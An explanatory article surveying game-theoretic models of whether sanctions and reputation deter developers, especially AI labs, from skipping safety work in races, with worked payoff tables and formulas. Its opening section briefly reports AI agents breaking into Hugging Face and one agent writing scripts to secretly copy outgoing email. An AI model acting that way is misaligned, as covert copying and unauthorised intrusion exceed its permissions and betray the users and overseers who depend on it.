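# Whether sanctions and reputation deter unsafe behaviour in technology races: what game-theoretic models show

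## Games, races and deterrence: the ideas needed

A technology race is a contest in which several developers compete for a prize that goes mostly to whoever finishes first, such as a patent, a dominant market share or a military lead. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that skips it moves faster, and people outside the firm often bear part of the damage when something goes wrong. Economists use game-theoretic models to find out when the prospect of consequences such as fines, lawsuits, retaliation by rivals or lost customers deters developers from skipping safety work. The theory grew out of the economics of repeated games, law enforcement and product quality. Most recent models take the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as their example.

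The question matters in late 2026 because AI developers are disclosing unsafe conduct by their own systems while they compete for leadership. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI reported on 18 November that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, four months after other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* also lists break-ins by Anthropic and Google models. In September the heads of several leading AI firms backed a call to slow down. The obstacle, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may reason that if it slows, a rival will press ahead.

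### A game between two firms

In the technical sense, a game is any situation in which the outcome for each party depends on what the others do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, covering every point at which the player has to choose. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values an outcome. A firm's payoff is most naturally read as profit, but it can include anything the firm cares about. In most models relevant to races, nobody can enforce a promise between the players unless the modeller adds an enforcer.

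Two firms, A and B, are developing the same product. Each either does the safety work (plays safe) or skips it to move faster (plays unsafe). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A plays unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B plays safe, A gets 3 by playing safe and 5 by playing unsafe. If B plays unsafe, A gets 0 by playing safe and 1 by playing unsafe. Unsafe play is better for A in both cases, so A does not have to guess what B will do or whether B is rational. The same holds for B, so both firms skip the safety work and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by playing safe.

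An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Both firms playing unsafe is an equilibrium, since a firm that switches to safe play on its own lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual safety is not an equilibrium, because either firm can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to unsafe play. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and the only one here gives each firm 1 when both could get 3 by playing safe. Taking turns at cutting corners would also be worse for both than mutual safety, because a firm that alternates between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

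This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that the single-shot argument depends only on the ranking of the payoffs. Being the lone defector beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats being the lone cooperator. Any numbers in that order could replace 5, 3, 1 and 0.

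A race can have a different structure if skipping safety work also endangers the firm that skips it. Suppose an unsafe firm faces an even chance of an accident that wipes out its payoff. On average its 5 becomes 2.5 and its 1 becomes 0.5, while a safe firm still gets 3 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. Safe play is now the better response to safe play (3 against 2.5), and unsafe play remains the better response to unsafe play (0.5 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both firms are safe and one where both are unsafe. Any accident risk above 40 per cent has the same effect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a deer only together and who each hunt hare instead if they doubt the other. Firms in a stag hunt need assurance that their rivals will play safe. Such assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a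 firm gains most from cheating when it is certain its rival will be safe.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, builds this distinction into a full model. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does; when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. The paper begins with remarks from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. The remarks fit a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since in both games each firm prefers 3 apiece to 1 apiece. The games differ in whether a firm would keep its word once the others had slowed, which can't be inferred from a statement of preference. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which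 concerns states rather than firms, likewise distinguishes four strategic situations by the risk of catastrophe and the gap in capability. In one, a race is the only stable outcome, while above certain thresholds of risk a pause becomes a country's best response.

### What a race adds, and what repetition adds

In the two-firm table, each company moves only once. In a race, progress accumulates over many moves, and the large reward comes at the end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose in every round between a safe move, which takes them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes them 1.5. The race ends after a number of rounds that the players do not know, and the leader collects a prize, which tied leaders share. Each round also gives each company a small payoff. A safe company earns 1.0 against a safe one and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while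 an unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe one and 2.0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play therefore earns more in every round, but each unsafe move raises the risk of a later setback.

The company that finishes ahead by any margin wins the whole prize, so a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe. If both companies play unsafe in every round, they finish level and split the prize, as they would if both always played safe.

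Repetition can deter unsafe play. If the firms in the table expect to meet again, each can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now. John Nash recognised this in his comments on a draft of Flood's report, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They include the strategy later called "grim": cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. Strategies of this type, under which a firm plays safe until it sees a rival play unsafe and then plays unsafe in return, are called trigger strategies. Against such a rival, a firm that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, when it could have had 3. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. A firm that values the future enough stays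 safe.

Nash also separated games with a known last round from games without one. In a known last round, no later punishment is possible, so both firms play unsafe. Since they expect this, they have no reason to play safe in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A race that one firm wins permanently has this kind of end. The more a firm has at stake in the finish, the less any later punishment matters to it, so a threat that restrains two firms sharing a market year after year may fail when the same firms race for control of it. Punishment also has to wait until an unsafe act is detected, and during this monitoring lag the cheating firm keeps what it gains.

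### Where consequences come from

A rival can respond to unsafe conduct by dropping its own safety work, which hurts the offender but usually hurts the rival too. The state can fine a firm, make it pay damages or stop it from operating. For example, California's complaint of 17 November against OpenAI demands civil penalties and cites the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. Firms can also make their own arrangements, such as a pledge whose signatories agree in advance to pay if they break it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews models of such pledges alongside models of ordinary penalties.

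Some of these consequences are sanctions and some are reputational losses. A sanction is a cost that someone imposes on the firm. A fine is a sanction, and so is a rival's retaliation, even when the rival acts purely out of self-interest. A calculating firm considers the expected sanction, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that someone imposes it.

A firm suffers a reputational loss when others stop dealing with it, even if none of them wants to punish it. Each customer who learns that a product is dangerous leaves for selfish reasons, and the departures add up. Han describes the general mechanism in models of cooperation, where interactions are "channelled to just those who cooperate" when players judge third parties by their past conduct.

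A sanction requires someone with the power and motive to impose it, while reputation requires customers who find out about the unsafe behaviour and can buy elsewhere. Customers also react mainly to dangers that affect them. If a firm's shortcuts endanger people who neither buy from it nor invest in it (third-party harm), its sales may not suffer, but a court can still make it pay. A legislature can set a fine at any level up to what the firm is able to pay, whereas customers can take away only the profit the firm expected from them. A firm close to collapse, or one that expects to win everything within a year, therefore has little to lose from a damaged reputation. A single event often triggers both sanctions and reputational damage, because a lawsuit can lead to a penalty and also reveal new information to customers.

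### Calculating players and imitating players

Modellers derive behaviour from payoffs in two ways. In one, each player knows the rules, anticipates the others' replies and chooses what is best for itself, and the modeller looks for equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose a development speed at every moment, from a full pause to an all-out race, while safety research advances at a constant rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end all their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper examines. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and at high risk all-out racing no longer is. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm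 that cheats builds up a lead before its rival can respond.

In the other style, firms copy whoever is doing well instead of looking ahead. This approach, evolutionary game theory, began in biology, where successful strategies spread because their carriers leave more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that strategies can also spread through culture, and that evolutionary assumptions about rationality are often more plausible for social systems than those of the first style.

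Unsafe behaviour can spread quickly when firms in a large industry meet at random and play the game in the two-firm table. Under one standard rule, each strategy's share is multiplied every period by its payoff divided by the industry average. If half the firms start out safe, a safe firm averages 1.5 and an unsafe one 3, so the safe share falls to a third. It then falls to about 18 per cent in the next period and about 6 per cent in the one after. Han's own rule adds chance: a firm compares itself with another picked at random and is more likely to copy it the better the other has done.

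Models of imitating firms and models of calculating firms agree on the plain dilemma. In a stag hunt, the outcome among imitators depends on how many firms start out safe. With the even chance of an accident from the earlier example, safe conduct spreads if more than half the industry starts out safe and dies out if less than half does. If firms calculate instead, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.

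Han's group also finds three regions when it models a race in AI development using imitation. At low risk, unsafe development spreads and everyone is better off, because the gains from speed exceed the expected damage. At high risk, safe development spreads. The dilemma zone is the range of risk and speed between these two, where unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all developed safely. This is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's result, in which restraint can survive in the middle region. But the models also differ in other ways, such as what a disaster destroys and how speed is rewarded, so the contrast can't be attributed to imitation alone. As a rough guide, models based on calculation suit a race between two or three large firms that watch each other closely, while models based on imitation suit a crowded industry whose members pick up prevailing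 practice.

### What a model can establish

A model shows which conditions produce which outcomes. For example, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a company that always plays safe with one that always plays unsafe, in a race with a prize of 100, nine rounds on average and the round payoffs given above. The unsafe company loses everything with probability *p*. Two safe companies split the prize and earn 59 each. An unsafe company facing a safe one would earn 121.6, which the risk reduces to 121.6 × (1 − *p*). Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium when *p* is about 0.515 or more, because switching to unsafe play then earns no more than 59. A safe company facing an unsafe one earns 5.4, and two unsafe companies earn 68 × (1 − *p*) each, so mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when *p* is about 0.921 or less. When *p* is between about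 0.515 and 0.921, both outcomes are equilibria.

These thresholds follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions can be disputed. The safe company's payoff of 5.4 includes no share of the prize, even when the unsafe leader has a setback and drops out. If any company, safe or unsafe, instead inherited the prize when its unsafe rival had a setback, and setbacks were independent, the upper threshold would fall from 0.921 to about 0.45. Whether safety is the better choice against an unsafe rival therefore depends largely on who gets the prize after a setback, and the model cannot establish that for a given industry.

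A model also cannot show how likely its conditions are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15 per cent as its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but acknowledges that the studies behind such figures carry significant uncertainty. That figure is the risk of a disaster for everybody, whereas *p* in the race just described is a company's private risk of losing its own winnings, so the 15 per cent cannot be used as *p* to conclude that everyone will play unsafe. Where two equilibria exist, even knowing the risk exactly would not be enough to predict the outcome until something else, such as past practice or a credible announcement, led the players to expect the same one. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), who work with evolutionary models, describe many of them as highly stylised and list the link between theory and real-world data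 among the problems still to solve.

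## Why competitors in a race cut back on safety

Developers usually do some of their safety work but not all of it, and competition reduces how much they choose to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated the size of this reduction with a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). They designed the model for AI, but it also applies to other technology races.

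### Safety as a matter of degree

In the model, several teams race to build a powerful technology. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's project runs, and its safety level is the probability that it succeeds, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

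A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Nobody in this model can fine a careless team or stop buying from it, so only the damage a team would itself suffer in a disaster restrains it.

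Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win is worth *es*, and the whole cut brings in *d* × *es*/μ. Against this, disaster becomes likelier by *d* in the share 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway, which costs *d*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

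*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With four teams it is 75 per cent. The risk rises because a team benefits from its precautions only when it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. A given cut in safety, however, still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

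Halving the enmity between the two teams brings them back to full safety. Doubling μ does the same, because it makes ability matter more in the race and risk-taking less. Much of the enmity is commercial, since a team minds losing less when the winner takes less of the market. Bova and colleagues show that if all firms pledge part of any winnings to causes they each value to some degree, their safety rises exactly as it would if enmity fell.

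### What rivals know about one another

When every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest one wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level only by dropping to *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, and 0.25 if enmity is 0.8. A close race between hostile teams is therefore dangerous even though the weaker team never wins.

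When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong teams can afford to be careful. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

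In both rows, the race is safest when competitors know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing both raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second.

Private knowledge also produces an exception to the rule that adding teams increases the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. With μ = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

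Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) make the outcome depend partly on chance. They model two states racing for a military technology, with a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, that sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5 per cent chance when *m* is 1 and about 65 per cent when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

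This changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because luck largely decides the contest, so a small cut in safety gains little, and two states that can see they are level quickly raise their safety in response. As in the older result, states that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

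Whether revealing how advanced each developer is helps therefore depends on decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to measure. They illustrate the mechanism with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they show how fast each side built and little about what safety work it skipped.

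Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs risky tests, each state's precautions protect it less, because part of the danger comes from the other side. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states contribute equally to overall safety, each state's safety level falls by 45 per cent, unless it was already at the maximum. This is a hazard externality, meaning that part of the risk one developer creates falls on others and doesn't affect its own decision.

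### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In the models described so far, safety sets a team back in the race but uses up no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that have limited resources and are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe once a firm reaches AGI rises.

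In a simple contest model, effort spent on speed brings a larger proportional return when there are more competitors. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equally fast firms raises its speed by 10 per cent, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent, an improvement of about a twentieth. If one of ten equally fast firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, an improvement of nearly a tenth.

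Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because quitting would not protect them from a catastrophe. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe whether or not it took part, and the two are equally likely. Reaching AGI is then worth −50 on average. A firm that drops out while its rivals continue still has an even chance of losing 200 and no chance of gaining 100, so dropping out is worth −100. Every firm therefore races, though all would prefer that none did. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he and one of his two co-authors work, discusses what this implies for firms that call for regulation while investing billions. Such calls need not be public-spirited, because a rule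 that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep pace.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger version of the same conclusion, finding that the size of the catastrophe does not deter players at all. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. This result depends on a player facing the same danger whatever it does. If its own speed adds to the danger, some of the risk still affects its decision, which is why a high enough risk does rule out all-out racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

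Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe at arrival depends on the critical number of firms. The risk falls in a market below that number, because firms that still expect to profit from AGI spend part of the extra resources on safety, and rises in a market above it, where the prize has negative value. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Wioletta Dziuda, another of the three, told UChicago Harris that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

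### How much delay a lab will accept

These results show the direction of the pressure. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure its strength by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a competing lab will accept the delay.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to research that makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. The race covers a takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the time spent at each dangerous level. Gan measures the net effect by the "value of a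 month", which is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the period). If the labs learned nothing from safety research, the value of a month would be negative and there would be no reason to slow down.

The incentives depend on four numbers. *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a lab marks down profit that arrives a month later. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value; the rest is business that surviving labs keep whether or not they win. Gan's main case has three labs, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5.

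Take three level labs and let one of them delay by a month. Postponed profit costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff. Its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which costs it another 2.5 per cent. The delay therefore has to be worth 2.75 per cent to the lab in reduced danger. But the lab's own research accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone removes only a third of what a month's delay by all three would remove. The value of a month must therefore be three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before the lab accepts. In symbols, it slows only if

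value of a month ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule all three labs slow together, so no lab's chance of winning changes. The industry as a unit counts the whole reduction in hazard and accepts the delay if the value of a month is at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent. The racing lab's threshold is 33 times as high, at 8.25 per cent a month, made up of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest over the prize.

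With these figures, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all follow the rule that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. A common rule that may delay arrival by no more than 12 months lowers the chance only to 47 per cent.

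Gan states that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months and 6 per cent follow from those inputs and from Gan's assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk. Gan chose the value of κ, which measures how strongly the market rewards a head start, to make racing labs choose the 50 per cent he had assumed. He did not observe it, so the 7.5 per cent is whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained. The common rule is best only for the labs, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to third parties.

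### Dividing the blame

Racing labs depart from the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only its own third of the hazard. Gan removes these two causes one at a time.

| | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing, both forces at work** | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| **Contest only** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
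| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Common rule, neither force** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent. Its share depends on the order because the two forces multiply. A lab that bears only a third of the hazard from its speed needs three times as much reason to slow down, so the externality triples the weight of the contest's rewards. With either force alone, labs do very little capability research.

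The split between the contest and the externality also depends on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan repeats the calculations with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the racing threshold is 1.7 per cent a month, about 7 times that of the common rule, and the rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed before the externality and 20 per cent if it is removed after, an average of 44. At this level of danger, the externality accounts for more of the racing than the contest does.

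Gan's calculation breaks down if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the externality alone would then push labs past the assumed 50 per cent, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable, but a reader who takes the survey medians as the full-speed risk cannot use his division of the blame.

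The threshold rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 per cent a month for two to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. The share of computing power spent on research rises from 11 per cent to 50, and then to the maximum of 95. These results assume that a larger industry is no more dangerous than a small one at the same pace, so each lab accounts for a smaller share of the hazard as labs are added and has less reason to limit it. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, labs need not race harder as their number grows, and may even slow down. The total danger still rises in every case Gan computes, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of it. Together with the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, these results make a fairly strong case that fragmentation is dangerous. The known exception is the race in which teams do not know each other's capabilities.

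Publishing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. If every lab released its capability findings at once, all labs would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so the race would end, and each lab's research would raise the danger and the benefits for everyone in the same proportion. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, releases come late, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish.

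### When one firm slows alone

Suppose one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts by itself the pace that a common rule would set, cutting its capability research from 50 to 0.06 per cent of its computing power. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint achieves only a slightly larger share. If the lab cuts to 10 per cent, its rivals cut to 46 per cent, and the industry gets 30 per cent of the gain from a common limit at that level.

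The rivals respond weakly because the restrained lab has removed its own hazard but hardly changed what they gain from speed. Once one lab is out of contention, the other two each have nearly an even chance of the prize. Because they already expect more, an extra month's lead raises their payoff by about 2.25 per cent instead of 2.5. Their threshold for accepting delay falls from 8.3 to roughly 7.5 per cent a month, which is still 30 times the threshold under the common rule.

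Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety induces its competitors to slow as well, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals also slow in Gan's main case, but he disputes how much they slow and whether they always do. When the race is nearly level, his rivals slow if the prize is larger than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business that each surviving lab keeps, where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs they always slow. With four, they slow only if the prize is worth more than eight times that business.

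Two assumptions explain much of the remaining difference between the budget model and Gan's. Firms in the budget model divide their resources between speed and safety, so a firm under less pressure to be fast can move resources into safety. Gan's labs cannot do this, because safety is fixed at 5 per cent. Any computing power they take out of research goes to customers, whose payments do not count in the labs' objective, so one lab's restraint affects the others only by changing the odds of winning the prize. The models also value second place differently. Gan guarantees each surviving lab a business of its own, which makes the relative size of the prize important, whereas the budget model mainly rewards being first. Neither model's assumptions obviously fit AI companies, which choose their safety budgets, as in the budget model, but also earn a good deal without being first, as in Gan's.

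In Gan's model, a joint promise on speed with no enforcement fails because, at the pace a common rule would set, each lab would still gain by breaking the promise. The labs also set their pace only once, so they cannot respond to a cheat by speeding up, as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes no such promise and leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

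A large enough penalty could instead remove the incentive to speed up. At the pace set by a common rule, a lab that arrives a month earlier than the others gains 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff and loses less than 0.1 per cent to the added danger. To deter the lab, the expected sanction for that first month would therefore have to be at least about 2.7 per cent of its expected payoff. If the authorities caught only half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to be twice that.

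## How unsafe conduct spreads by imitation, and what peer sanctions and rewards change

Each lab in Gan's model calculates its best pace in advance. In a more crowded industry, firms may instead copy competitors who are doing well, so unsafe conduct can spread without any firm having weighed the danger. Most later work extends the model of this process that Han, Pereira and colleagues built in *To regulate or not* (2019).

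### The race and its payoffs

Two firms race to complete a technology that takes *W* rounds of careful work. A safe firm pays *c* for safety in each round and advances one step. An unsafe firm pays nothing for safety and advances *s* > 1 steps, so it finishes after *W*/*s* rounds. In each round of the race, the firms split a market income *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and firms that finish together share it.

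Unsafe play carries two dangers. With probability *p*, a disaster wipes out everything that an always-unsafe firm has earned, including the prize. A firm that is unsafe in only half its rounds runs half that risk. Separately, there is a probability *f* in each round that others find out about the unsafe work and refuse the firm's products. The firm then earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival gets the whole income. Each firm's average payoff from one round, leaving out the prize and the risk of disaster, is:

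| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm plays safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | *fb* + (1 − *f*)*b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Firm plays unsafe** | (1 − *f*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *f*²)*b*/2 |

The bottom right entry combines two cases. An unsafe firm that escapes exposure earns half the income if its unsafe rival also escapes, and all of it if the rival is exposed.

Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If nobody exposes unsafe work, these values give the same payoffs per round as the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, from 0.6 for a safe firm facing an unsafe one to 2.4 for the unsafe firm.

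In a short race the prize dwarfs these sums. With *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round to a firm that wins at safe speed. An unsafe winner finishes in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it. Averaged over the race, with the prize included, the payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
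| **Firm always unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *p*) | 77 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 0.6, an unsafe firm earns 61 against a safe rival and 30.8 against an unsafe one. In both cases a firm earns more by being unsafe, but two unsafe firms each earn less than the 51 they would each earn if both were safe.

### How a practice takes over an industry

The model places these firms in an industry of, say, 100, where each firm races against the others and sticks to one strategy. When a firm compares its average payoff with that of a randomly chosen other firm, it copies the other's strategy with probability

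1/(1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much more the other firm earns and β measures how strongly success drives copying. With β = 0.1, a firm copies a rival that earns 10 more with probability 73 per cent, and one that earns 10 less with probability 27 per cent, so mistakes are common. With β = 0.01 the first figure falls to 52 per cent, which is close to copying at random.

Han and colleagues assume that firms so rarely try a different strategy on their own initiative that the industry settles on one practice before the next experiment. The industry is therefore almost always entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and its long-run behaviour depends on whether a switch from safe to unsafe is more likely than the reverse. When *p* is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a single unsafe firm in a safe industry of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of converting all the others, while a single safe firm in an unsafe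 industry has almost no chance.

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant over another if it is the more likely of the two to take over in this way. In a large industry, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more when half the firms play each.

### The two boundaries in a short race

Two thresholds of risk follow from the payoffs. Because the prize is so large, the derivation can ignore the income from individual rounds. An industry of safe firms earns more than an industry of unsafe firms when

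*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

For the test of risk dominance, add up what each strategy earns against one safe and one unsafe rival. A safe firm gets half the prize from the first and nothing from the second. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize from the first and half from the second, sooner but with the risk of disaster. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant when

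*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the dilemma zone lies between 0.33 and 0.78. Safe conduct spreads above this zone and unsafe conduct spreads below it, and the firms benefit in both cases.

As the speed gained by cutting corners increases, both boundaries of the dilemma zone rise but move closer together. The zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89 at *s* = 3, and from 0.09 to 0.70 when cutting corners makes a firm only 10 per cent faster. It is wider in the second case because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize while adding little to what the industry as a whole gains from speed.

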